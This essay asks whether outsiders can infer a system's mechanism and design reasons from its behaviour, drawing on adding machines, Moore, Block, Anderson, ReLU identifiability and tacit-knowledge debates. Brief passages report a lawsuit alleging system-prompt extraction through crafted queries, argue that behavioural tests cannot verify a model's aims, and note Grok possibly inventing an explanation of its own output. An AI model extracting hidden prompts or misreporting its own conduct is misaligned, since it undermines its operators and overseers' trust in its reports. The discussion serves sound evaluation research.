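# Tacit knowledge and the "special sauce" objection: does behaviour reveal why a system is built as it is?

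## What the special sauce objection claims

The special sauce objection is that outsiders cannot tell from a system's behaviour what makes it work, or why its makers built it the way they did. The claim could apply to a rival's factory or a calculator in a sealed case, but much of the current argument concerns artificial intelligence, where companies sell access to programs and keep many details of how they built them secret.

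The name "special sauce objection" is informal and seems to have no standard definition. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, lists "a recipe, a special sauce, or a novel way to produce goods efficiently" among the things a company may want to hide from competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* uses "secret sauce" for the hidden instructions inside an AI product. These terms can therefore refer to a method of production or to part of the product, so it helps to separate the things an outsider might be trying to find out.

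### From behaviour to reasons

The objection attacks an inference that people make all the time, usually without noticing the joins. It has four steps:

1. Behaviour: what an outsider can record of a system, meaning its outputs for given inputs and sometimes also its timing and errors.
2. Function: the complete rule that pairs every possible input with an output, whatever computes it.
3. Mechanism: the internal parts and steps that produce the outputs.
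4. Design rationale: the reasons for which the makers chose this design over others.

Suppose three sealed machines can each add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The table machine stores 10,000 answers, one for each of the 100 × 100 pairs, and looks up the right one. The carrying machine adds the units, carries a one if they come to ten or more, and then adds the tens, as children learn to do at school. The counting machine starts at the first number and moves up by one as many times as the second number indicates. Given 38 and 47, all three machines show 85.

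Getting from behaviour to function is easy here, because an observer can try all 10,000 pairs. After 9,999 of them, though, she would still be guessing about the last one. Her guess is a good one if the box carries, since the same few parts handle every sum, but a worse one if it uses a table, where each entry could be wrong independently. How much she can infer about untested pairs from tested ones depends on the mechanism, which she doesn't know yet. For richer inputs, nobody can try every case, since ten words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 already allow about $10^{47}$ sequences.

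Once she has finished all 10,000 pairs, she knows the function, but all three boxes compute the same one, so more typing cannot tell them apart. This is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well.

Timing the machines would help. The table machine takes the same time for every sum, while the counting machine needs 61 steps for 5 + 61 and only 5 for 61 + 5. The carrying machine works through the columns, and the order of the numbers doesn't affect its time. But a builder who wanted to hide the design could make every box show its answer after two seconds, which would remove these differences, so timing is evidence about mechanism only if we assume that nobody has done this.

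Faults reveal more, and they are harder to disguise. If the table loses one entry, one sum fails while the other 9,999 stay right. If the lever that carries from the units jams, 38 + 47 comes out as 75, and every sum whose units add up to ten or more (4,500 of the 10,000) is too low by exactly ten. If the counter skips from 59 to 61, 5 + 61 gives 67 while 61 + 5 still gives 66. An outsider can wait for faults like these to happen, but causing them on purpose is an intervention, and for that she has to open the box.

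The designs also differ in how they must change if a customer asks for three-digit numbers. The table has to grow to 1,000,000 entries. The carrying machine needs one more column of the kind it already has. The counting machine needs a counter that goes higher, and its user has to wait longer for some sums, since 5 + 999 takes 999 steps.

Opening the boxes reveals the mechanism but does not complete the fourth step, which is to explain why the maker chose it. The observer can explain the limit of 99 in one sense, because the carrying machine has two input columns and two columns hold nothing larger. But the mechanism doesn't show why the maker stopped at two. The customer may have been a shop where nothing cost more than 99 cents, a third column may have cost too much, or the box may have been for a classroom whose syllabus stopped at 99. The wheels and levers would look the same in each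 case. The mechanism does rule out some reasons, since nobody who cared mainly about speed would have built the counting machine. To choose among the rest, the observer needs evidence from outside the box, such as the customer's order, the budget or the maker's own explanation.

### Systems whose parts nobody chose

Someone chose every part of the carrying machine. Much of AI now works differently, and the difference matters for the last two steps.

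A neural network is a program that passes data through layers of simple, connected processing units, and its weights are the strengths of those connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as the process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the network's mistakes, so that the network learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. A language model is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply. Companies usually add a system prompt, which the AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* describes as hidden text that comes before every consumer's interaction with the model and sets out its role and values.

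The makers of such a model therefore write a training procedure, and the procedure produces the mechanism. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." If someone asks why a particular part of the network is there, there may be no designer's reason of the kind that exists for the carrying machine. The makers had a reason for the training method, and a causal story explains how training led to the part, but possibly nobody ever wanted the part.

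An episode at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrates the point. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The following spring, OpenAI published the system prompt for its coding tool, which told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Outsiders could now read the instruction, but according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, they learned the reason for it only when OpenAI explained it later that week.

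*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained it with a reward, a score that training pushes the model to raise. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward favoured answers with creature words. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting.

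An outsider who switched the personality on and off might have noticed where the goblins clustered. The reward scores were in OpenAI's own records. It is also notable that OpenAI reached its explanation without examining the model's mechanism at all; it went from behaviour straight to the history of training. What it found there was no design rationale for goblins, since the company had wanted playfulness and got the creatures by accident. (The evidence is a comparison of scores and word counts. The post does not report how a model trained without that reward turned out, which would have been the better test.)

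### Two senses of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides what someone or something does, though nobody states it and perhaps nobody could. The term covers two things here.

Tacit knowledge can mean a rule inside a system or a skill in the people who made it. Native speakers follow many rules of grammar that they have never heard anyone state, and the carrying machine follows the rule "carry one at ten", which appears nowhere on its display. The mechanic who built the machine may have filed its lever until the movement felt right, and may be unable to write down how much to file. The philosopher Michael Polanyi meant this human skill when he wrote that people know more than they can tell.

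A rule inside the system and the skill of its makers cause trouble at different places in the inference. The rule is part of the system's mechanism, so an observer who wants to find it has to infer more than the function the system computes. The makers' skill is part of how the system came to work, and it can be harder to learn than a secret, because a company that sincerely tried to publish everything could still leave out the important part.

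### The company's use and the sceptic's use

Companies use the objection to defend secrecy. They argue that a product does not show how they made it, and that publishing the method would give competitors what they cannot learn by buying the product. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made this argument against a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to Hattingh, xAI says its trade secrets (information that the law protects while it stays secret and valuable) lie in its judgments about which datasets to use and how to use them. It also argues that the public would find the details largely unintelligible and uninteresting.

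Hattingh doubts that a summary would reveal the secret. A company can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the filtering rule, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries under the law. This seems right, but a summary can still give something away. A company that says "We use a table" reveals that the table exists, though not its 10,000 entries, and that might have helped a competitor who could only time the system's responses. The argument therefore has to be about how much detail the law requires and what that detail is worth.

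Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much sauce there is to protect, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They define the sauce as a developer's systematic advantage over others that spend the same amount of computation on training. Among the most capable models, greater computation explained 80–90% of performance. The advantage showed up more in small, efficient models. Estimates for individual companies varied enormously, with DeepSeek getting 2.3 times as much out of its computation as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. These figures come from a regression on scores in a single main test, so they reflect any consistent difference between companies, which could include a habit of training towards that test. The study is still an unusual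 counterexample to the broadest form of the objection, because it estimated the value of the sauce from the outside, without information about what the sauce consists of.

The company's argument has a further difficulty when the special sauce is a system prompt. OpenEvidence, an AI company, sued its competitor Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway extracted its prompt by typing specially crafted requests into the product. According to JD Supra, OpenEvidence described the prompt in its complaint as a proprietary and extremely valuable asset, and Pathway replied that questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering. If the allegation is true, the product's behaviour revealed the text that OpenEvidence meant to hide.

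Some transparency proposals try to get around the company's objection by asking what a model can do and is meant to do, but not how it was built. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that companies announce when a model has reached a major new capability, without giving the proprietary details of how. It also proposes that they publish a model specification, a written account of how the model is meant to behave, so that users can tell intended behaviour from unintended. OpenAI already publishes one, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "an interface, not an implementation". The specification gives the intended behaviour and some of the reasons for it, but leaves out the exact training recipe. This makes part of the fourth step public but keeps the third closed.

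Sceptics about outside testing use the objection for nearly the opposite purpose. They say that people who only test a system cannot know why it acts as it does, however good the results look. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in very different ways, one relying on features that generalise and the other on shortcuts that fail in new conditions. OpenAI concedes that its own models can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in situations that training did not cover. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point formally for tests of whether a model has the aims its makers intended, stating that a finite record of inputs and outputs does not identify what lies behind them. The paper proposes adding records of the model's internal states but does not claim that this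 would solve the problem in general.

xAI's chatbot Grok gave the public a taste of the difficulty when it began answering unrelated questions with rants about "white genocide" in South Africa. Everyone could see the behaviour. The company blamed a rogue employee and published its system prompt, and Grok itself attributed the rants to a line that someone had added to the prompt. But the AI Futures Project notes that Grok may have made this up, and that some people suspected a peripheral tool instead. The rants alone could not decide between these explanations.

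The objection doesn't make behavioural tests worthless, and most sceptics don't claim that it does. Barez and colleagues call them essential for fast, cheap screening. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026), which defends the study of behaviour as a route to scientific understanding, treats examining a system's internals as complementary. Someone who only wants correct sums has little reason to care which of the three boxes they use.

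Both uses need the premise that an outsider cannot work out the mechanism and the reasons behind it from recorded behaviour. A company needs only a weak version, that working the method out costs a rival more than reading about it would. Even so, the rival may not need the true method. A manufacturer who wants to sell adding machines can build any of the three without knowing which one the original uses. The sceptic needs a stronger version, that no feasible amount of testing would settle the question, though this need only hold in the few cases where a mistake is dangerous. A company that relies on the premise in court gives the sceptic some help, because if rivals cannot tell from the product how the company made it, a regulator who tests the product will have trouble telling as well.

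## What outside observation can fix in principle

An observer can test a machine that adds numbers up to 99 on every pair. With most systems, she can test only some inputs and has to infer the rest. Mathematicians, philosophers and psychologists have worked out fairly exactly how far such inferences can go, which depends mostly on what she knew beforehand.

### How many rules still fit

A box with ten switches and a lamp has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible switch settings. A rule for the lamp assigns "on" or "off" to each setting, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

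Suppose the observer tries 1,000 settings, almost 98% of the total. The lamp could be on or off in each of the remaining 24, so $2^{24}$ rules (16,777,216) still fit everything she has seen. For any untested setting, exactly half of those rules turn the lamp on, so the record alone gives her no reason to expect it to be on rather than off.

Now suppose she knows from the maker's catalogue that the lamp comes on when at least some fixed number of switches are on. There are only 12 such rules, from "at least 0", where the lamp is always on, to "at least 11", where it never is. She can find the right one in four tests, starting with five switches on, because each test cuts the list roughly in half. Or suppose she knows that the lamp comes on when an odd number of switches in some chosen group are on. There are 1,024 possible groups, but she can identify the right one in ten tests by turning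 on each switch alone and seeing whether the lamp comes on.

An outside observer who knows nothing about a system's rule can still test a proposed one, if she settles for a rule that is nearly always right. Suppose the system has an enormous number of possible inputs, and the proposed rule correctly predicts its output on 1,000 of them picked at random. A rule that was wrong on more than 0.3% of inputs would have had less than a 5% chance of doing that, so she can be fairly confident that this one is nearly always right. That is enough for many purposes, but 1,000 random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing a fault that occurs on one input in a million, and the result doesn't cover users whose inputs differ from the ones she sampled.

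### Machines that remember

The lamp depends only on how the switches are set now. Many systems also depend on what happened earlier. Edward Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, worked out what an outsider can learn about them. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states, and its output depends on its present state. When someone presses a key, the machine moves to a new state that depends on the key and the old state.

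Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine of unknown size. Suppose an observer has pressed 1,000 keys, and a machine with three states would account for everything she saw. A second machine, with the same three-state pattern plus a counter, could produce the same record and then behave differently from the 1,001st press onwards. Pressing more keys doesn't solve the problem, because a machine with a bigger counter would still fit the longer record. Testing many identical copies of the machine doesn't help either.

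But with its counter, the rival needs about 3,000 states, while the original needs three. If the observer knows that the machine has at most five, she can rule out the rival. Moore showed that if two machines with at most $n$ states each ever behave differently, some sequence of at most $2n-1$ presses will reveal it. With five states, that means nine presses. If the box has two keys and a reset button, there are $2^9 = 512$ sequences of nine presses, and once she has run them all, she knows what the machine will do for any sequence, even one a million presses long.

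A bound on the machine's size makes an otherwise hopeless problem finite. An observer then recovers the function and the smallest set of states that could produce it. The real machine may have more states, since two states that never lead to different outputs look like one from outside.

The reset button matters as well. Suppose a box with an unlit lamp is in one of three states, A, B or C. The left key lights the lamp only from A, and the right key only from C. Any press that fails to light the lamp puts the box in A. If the box starts in B, the observer can never find this out. Pressing the left key leaves her unsure between B and C, and pressing the right key leaves her unsure between A and B. Either way the box is now in A, so further presses tell her nothing more about where it started. With a reset button or a second copy of the box, she could try both keys from the starting state.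 Moore compared this kind of case to the uncertainty principle in physics.

A test can be finite and still take far too long. For example, a lock might have ten keys and a six-digit code, where a wrong digit sends the machine back to the start and a lamp lights only after the sixth correct digit. This lock needs only seven states. To be certain that a box whose lamp has never lit isn't such a lock, an observer has to enter all million codes, which takes at least eleven days at one press a second. With a twelve-digit code, the lock needs thirteen states and the test takes more than 30,000 years. This is about the strongest example for someone who doubts that outside testing can establish safety, because the machine is tiny and the observer knows its maximum size, yet she still can't practically test for the one behaviour that matters.

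### A table that can hold a conversation

Even an observer who overcame these obstacles and knew the complete function would still have to infer the mechanism from it. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that shows how wide the gap between the two can be. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The view descends from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time and tries to tell which is which.

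Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation people could type in an hour, provided at least one side's contributions are sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way until the hour is up. If the programmers did their job, the machine can answer anything sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

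The obvious objection is the size of the list. Block takes up an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, quite arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them also make sense. An hour's test might need 100 sentences, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a more economical machine, which stores a branching tree in which the programmers supply only one reply to each remark. On the same figures, only the interrogator's 50 remarks now multiply, so the tree has about $10^{750}$ branches. Even if the interrogator had just ten remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be $10^{50}$, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

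None of this troubles Block much, because his opponents made a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim, whether or not anyone could build it. He does suggest ways to shrink the machine. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and the machine could aim only to match an ordinary person who gets bored and misreads things. It could also combine a small tree with the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Block concedes that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, and that for a long enough test the machine might be so large that it would collapse into a black hole.

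For an observer with an actual box in front of her, though, the size changes a great deal. If the box fits on a desk and talks sensibly for an hour about whatever she chooses, it can't be working from a complete table. It must be producing at least some of its replies with parts that it uses again in other conversations. She has learned something about the mechanism from its behaviour and a rough measurement of the box, without opening it. This seems to be a good reply to anyone who cites Block's machine as proof that behaviour says nothing about mechanism. (It only works if she chooses the topics. A modest table could get through an hour of predictable questions.)

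Some of Block's opponents proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that they have accepted his conclusion, because the new definition includes a condition on what happens inside the system.

Size rules out the table but leaves many other mechanisms. Block imagines Martians who are behaviourally indistinguishable from humans but whose minds work as if an engineer had made different choices. One design draws inferences directly from English sentences. Another first translates English into an artificial logical language, which simplifies the rules of inference but adds the work of translation. Both designs could be compact, and Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call either unintelligent. He also describes a robot that works out what a particular person would say by applying a complete theory of that person's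 psychology. This robot may not explode in size either, because a longer conversation only requires repeating the same calculation more times.

Another objection is that the programmers have to know the test's length in advance, but an examiner could stop at a random time. Block replies that people have limits too, since few could pass a test that lasted ninety years. His critic can say that people would go on indefinitely if it weren't for death, boredom and limited memory. That may well be true, but to say it the critic has to describe the separate parts of the human mind, which the original view was supposed to do without. As with Moore's rival with the counter, a test of any given length cannot show whether the system's limit lies just beyond it.

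### Pictures, descriptions and mimicry

Block's table is an extreme case, but observation may also fail to decide between two reasonable theories of the same mind. In the 1970s, psychologists studying mental imagery disagreed about whether people who picture something use an inner picture or a description built from propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute, and gave a general proof.

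He divides a model of the mind into three stages. An encoding process $E$ turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal representation $I$. A process $T$ transforms the representation, perhaps many times over. A decoding process $D$ turns the result into a response. Now take a different kind of representation and a translation $f$ that gives each $I$ a counterpart $f(I)$. The translation must never merge two representations that the first model keeps apart, and it must be possible to compute both $f$ and the reverse translation $f^{-1}$. The rival model then uses these processes:

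$$E^*(S) = f(E(S)), \qquad T^*(J) = f(T(f^{-1}(J))), \qquad D^*(J) = D(f^{-1}(J))$$

where $J$ is any representation of the new kind. In words, $T^*$ translates back, performs the original step and translates forward again. If the first model moves from $I$ to $T(I)$, the rival moves from $f(I)$ to $f(T(I))$. It stays in step all the way, and in the end it gives the same response.

Anderson claims that the rival can also match reaction times, but he has to assume that it works faster. If the first model takes ten milliseconds for one step, the rival must complete two translations and the original step in the same ten milliseconds. He saw nothing in the physiology of the time that would rule this out.

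The rival may not seem like a real alternative, since it seems to run the original model behind a translator. Anderson's example is meant to answer this worry. In experiments by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, people saw tilted letters and judged whether each was normal or a mirror image. A picture model could store the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turn the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compare it with a stored copy. A propositional model could store a list of the letter's lines, their lengths, and their angles from an axis. According to the formula, the second model should convert its list into the grid, turn the grid, and convert the result back into a list. But turning the letter changes only the angle of orientation in the description, so the model can change that number in small steps without using a picture. Anderson finds this model, if anything, the more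 plausible of the two.

The claim drew criticism at once, including Hayes-Roth's *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978) and a reply from Zenon Pylyshyn, who himself favoured descriptions over pictures. Pylyshyn's case rests on the intermediate states between input and output. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, only indirect evidence about these states could favour one of several programs that behave alike. Pylyshyn considered the main evidence of this kind to be "relative complexity evidence", meaning how the work a task requires varies with the input, which shows up in timing and errors.

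Suppose people take longer to judge letters with a larger tilt. A program that stores the tilt as a number could change it from 90 to 0 in one step, so the programmer has to add smaller steps to match the human times. Anderson replies that the small steps are just as arbitrary in a model that stores the letter as a picture, so the times don't favour that model. He seems to be right, since a computer can also calculate the final position of every dot in the picture directly.

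One experiment therefore does little to settle which model is right. Fewer models fit when each has to explain many tasks using the same basic operations at the same speeds. If changing a stored angle is slow when people judge letters, it should be slow in other tasks too. Anderson's proof allows a rival for any single model, but the rival may have to use a different speed for every task. Pylyshyn insisted that a theorist also needs independent evidence for the basic operations.

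Anderson goes some way towards this. He discusses results of Cooper's that seem to indicate that complexity slows the matching of verbal material but not of pictures. A model with only one kind of representation could reproduce this by matching verbal material more slowly than necessary, which he calls "outrageously inefficient". He therefore allows that efficiency and parsimony (preferring the theory with fewer assumptions) might show whether the mind has one kind of representation or several, though he doesn't think they would show what the representations are like. The two criteria can also conflict. Parsimony favours a single code for everything, but he leans towards three on grounds of efficiency, because INTERLISP, a programming language he knew, needed separate formats for lists, arrays and strings of text to run well.

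Errors narrow the choice in a similar way. Pylyshyn had pointed out that people who forget part of a scene tend to lose a meaningful part, such as one object, rather than an arbitrary patch. This counts against the theory that the mind stores one large photograph, but not against Anderson's own picture model, which stores a chessboard as several small overlapping pictures, each showing a meaningful group of pieces. Losing one of those pictures would produce the same kind of forgetting.

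Timing and errors can rule out particular models, and Anderson notes that when a model fails, all of its exact mimics fail too. Ruling out a whole family of models is much harder. Anderson accepted that direct observation of the brain could in principle settle the question, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would manage it.

### Networks whose weights show from outside

In the cases so far, the mechanism has mostly been hidden. But in some systems, including some neural networks, nearly all of the mechanism can be inferred from the function.

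A rectified linear unit (ReLU) multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. In a ReLU network, each layer of these units feeds into the next, and the final output is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs.

A network with one input $x$ and one unit might compute $3 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 4)$. Its output is zero until $x$ reaches 2 and then rises with slope 6. An observer who plots the output sees a line with a bend. The position of the bend shows where the unit switches on, and the change in slope shows how strongly the unit affects the output. But she cannot tell whether the 6 came from 2 × 3 or from 1 × 6, because $6 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)$ is the same function. In general, multiplying what goes into a unit by a positive number and dividing what comes out by the same number leaves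 the function unchanged, so no outside observation can detect it. In a larger network, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged.

Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, asked whether there are other changes of this sort. They considered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. For every such architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect), they constructed a network whose weights are identifiable, meaning that its function determines them completely apart from reordering and rescaling. The theorem does not cover every network with that architecture. For instance, if a unit never switches on, its outgoing weights could be anything.

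David Rolnick and Konrad Kording (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned the idea into a procedure. With several inputs, the bend becomes a crease through the space of possible inputs. The observer searches along straight lines through this space for points where the slope changes, then follows the crease from each point. A unit in the first layer makes a straight crease, while a later unit's crease changes direction where it meets the crease of an earlier unit, because the signal reaching the later unit changes there. The observer can use this to work out a unit's layer as well as its weights. Rolnick and Kording prove that this often works, and they recovered small networks in experiments.

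This result is striking because it recovers the wiring from outputs, but the observer has to know what kind of network she is looking at. Suppose she sees the line that bends at 2 and doesn't know that there is only one unit. Two units of half the strength, $3 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) + 3 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, produce the same line. So does a network with a second layer that does nothing, because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once.

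A more troublesome case arises if the network might also have a direct connection from input to output. For any number $z$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$$

so the same line could come from $6(x-2) + 6 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$. In the first network the unit is active when $x$ is above 2, and in this one it is active when $x$ is below 2. Someone who wanted to know which inputs the unit responds to would get opposite answers from two networks with identical outputs. If she can't even assume that signals flow in one direction, the list of rivals also includes recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in.

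The procedure also requires the observer to be able to choose any input and read the output as an exact number, because rounding can hide a slight bend. She has to find every crease. A language model that replies in text gives her much less access than this, and it usually contains components other than ReLU units, so neither theorem applies to it directly.

### What the observer has to know first

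Each of these results gives the observer something in exchange for an assumption that she has to bring with her.

| Case | What she must know beforehand | What behaviour can then settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ten switches and a lamp | The kind of rule, such as a threshold | The exact rule, in a handful of tests |
| Moore's machines | A maximum number of states, and a way to reset | The function for inputs of every length |
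| Block's conversation machine | How much the box could possibly store | That it isn't a complete table |
| Anderson's rival models | Which basic operations the mind has and how long they take | Which of the remaining models fit the timing and errors |
| ReLU networks | The type of network, with exact outputs for any chosen input | The weights, apart from order and scale |

An observer can't always learn from a machine's behaviour the maximum number of states it could have. If a lamp lights for one six-digit code and nothing else, she can conclude that the machine has at least seven states, but no amount of typing will show that it has no more than that. The upper limit has to come from the maker's documents, the size of the box, or experience of how people usually build such things. A company that publishes its network's architecture but keeps the weights secret may therefore be revealing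 more than it seems to, both to people who want to test the system and to rivals who want to copy it.

The assumption can also be wrong. Suppose the observer believes that a box with two keys has at most five states. She runs all 512 sequences of nine presses, and the lamp stays dark. She concludes that it will stay dark forever, which follows from her assumption. If the box is actually a lock with a ten-press code, her conclusion is false, but nothing in her record shows this.

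## When a system tacitly knows a rule

When several rules fit everything a system does, what would make one of them the rule it actually follows? Philosophers first argued about this in the case of which grammar the speakers of a language follow.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In a 1970 paper, *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, as the law of gravity describes a falling stone. A rule guides someone, Quine thought, only if she knows it and can state it, like a student of French who recites a rule about participles as she writes. The linguist Noam Chomsky had proposed something in between, that native speakers know the grammar of their language tacitly and that this knowledge guides what they say,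 although they can't state the rules.

Quine objected that too many grammars fit what a speaker says. For example, one grammar builds "Kim eats apples" by joining "eats" to "apples" and then adding "Kim", while another joins "Kim" to "eats" and then adds "apples". If both grammars generate exactly the sentences of English, everything the speaker says fits both, and she cannot state either. "Does" can stand in for "eats apples", which suggests that those two words form a unit, but this is a fact about which other sentences are English, and both grammars could be written to generate those sentences too. It is hard to see what else the speaker could know that would favour one grammar over the other.

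### A language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans offered an answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c, …) and ten predicates (F, G, H, …). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a is John's name and F means "bald", then Fa means that John is bald.

Two theories give all 100 sentences the same meanings. The list theory has an axiom for each sentence, such as "Fa is true if and only if John is bald". The word theory has only 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them. It reaches the meaning of Fa in steps:

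1. The name a denotes John.
2. The predicate F applies to an object if and only if the object is bald.
3. A sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to what its name denotes.
4. So Fa is true if and only if John is bald.

Both theories fit a speaker who understands every sentence, but they differ about how she could have learned the language and how she might lose it. Suppose she has heard F with every name and a with every predicate. That makes 19 sentences, because Fa belongs to both groups. If she has a separate piece of knowledge for each sentence, she should not understand the other 81, but if she has one for each word, she should understand them the first time she hears them.

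Loss works in a similar way. If a speaker forgets the name "a", they lose all ten sentences that contain it at once. Someone with 100 separate pieces of knowledge could lose the same ten by bad luck, but if ten sentences vanished at random, the chance that they would all share a word is about one in 866 billion.

Revision is the third kind of evidence. Suppose someone tells the speaker that Fa means Harry is bald, not John, because a was Harry's name all along. If she knows what the individual words mean, she will now take Ga and Ha to be about Harry as well. If she has only a list of sentence meanings, she will correct the entry for Fa but still take the other nine sentences containing a to be about John.

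A disposition can simply be a regularity in what someone does, and in that sense a disposition for each word is only another way of describing dispositions for whole sentences. Evans therefore used "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, to mean an underlying state that causes the regularity. To know the word theory tacitly, a speaker must have 20 such states, one for each word. Two of these states help cause her response to any given sentence, and each state helps cause her responses to ten sentences.

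The common cause has to be of the right kind, because a list can produce some of the same evidence as a tacitly known rule. Suppose a phrase book has one page for each name, with ten sentences on each page. Tearing out a page removes all ten sentences that share a name, just as if the owner had forgotten a word. But correcting the line for Fa leaves the other nine lines unchanged, and the page doesn't help the owner understand a sentence that the printer left out. So the page is a common cause of losing the sentences, but not of understanding them.

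### Wright's doubts and Davies's refinement

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, noticed that Evans's account has 20 states for 21 axioms. The axiom without a state is the one for combining words, which the word theory needs to derive the meaning of any sentence. Evans doesn't need a state for it because he defines knowing a name partly by what the speaker does when she hears it with a predicate she knows, and knowing a predicate by what she does when she hears it with a name she knows. Wright finds this circularity uncomfortable, since no one could understand either definition without already understanding the other.

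In *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987), Martin Davies proposed that a speaker tacitly knows a theory if the causes of her abilities mirror the theory's derivations. Wherever the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, a single state in the speaker must help to explain why she understands all of them. His subtitle, "Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?", apparently refers to the difference between 20 axioms and 21, which could matter on this approach. If a speaker still knew whom each name stood for and what each predicate meant but could no longer understand any sentence, that would be evidence of a separate state for combining names and predicates.

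A deeper doubt is whether any of this is knowledge. Evans himself supplied the argument, with the example of a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can use the belief in many ways. She might keep the food from her children, give it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. The rat can only avoid the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food once made it sick and it now stays away. A speaker's supposed knowledge that a denotes John likewise has only one use, which is to help her work out what sentences mean. Wright suspects that the argument is decisive against treating the axioms as beliefs, and Evans accepted this. "Tacit knowledge" in their debate therefore means a causal structure inside the speaker, and showing that a system has it does not show that the system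 believes anything.

Wright also asks why the causal structure should favour the word theory. Someone could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a note that a single state in the brain plays a part in every sentence containing a. Together, the list and the note would explain the patterns of learning and loss as well as the word theory does. But Evans seems to have a reply based on revision. When the speaker learns that a is Harry's name, we can predict from the note that ten sentences may change together, but not what they will mean afterwards. We can predict their new meanings from the word theory, because it specifies what the state contributes. A supporter of the list could add that information to the note, but the note would then contain the word theory.

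Wright's own proposal starts from homing pigeons. A theorist could write a program that takes in what a pigeon can sense in an unfamiliar place and works out which way it should fly. Whether pigeons embody such a program is a separate, empirical question, and the program's axioms need not correspond one to one with states of the bird's brain. Supporters of Evans have replied that the proposal presupposes the mirroring it was meant to replace. Wright admits that someone still has to explain what it is for a system to "embody" information.

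### Whether a neural network can meet the standard

Davies applied the account to neural networks in 1990, and Budding (2025) applies it to current language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* She places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, whatever happens inside. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule its behaviour matches, but Budding adds that even a successful test like this doesn't identify the internal parts responsible.

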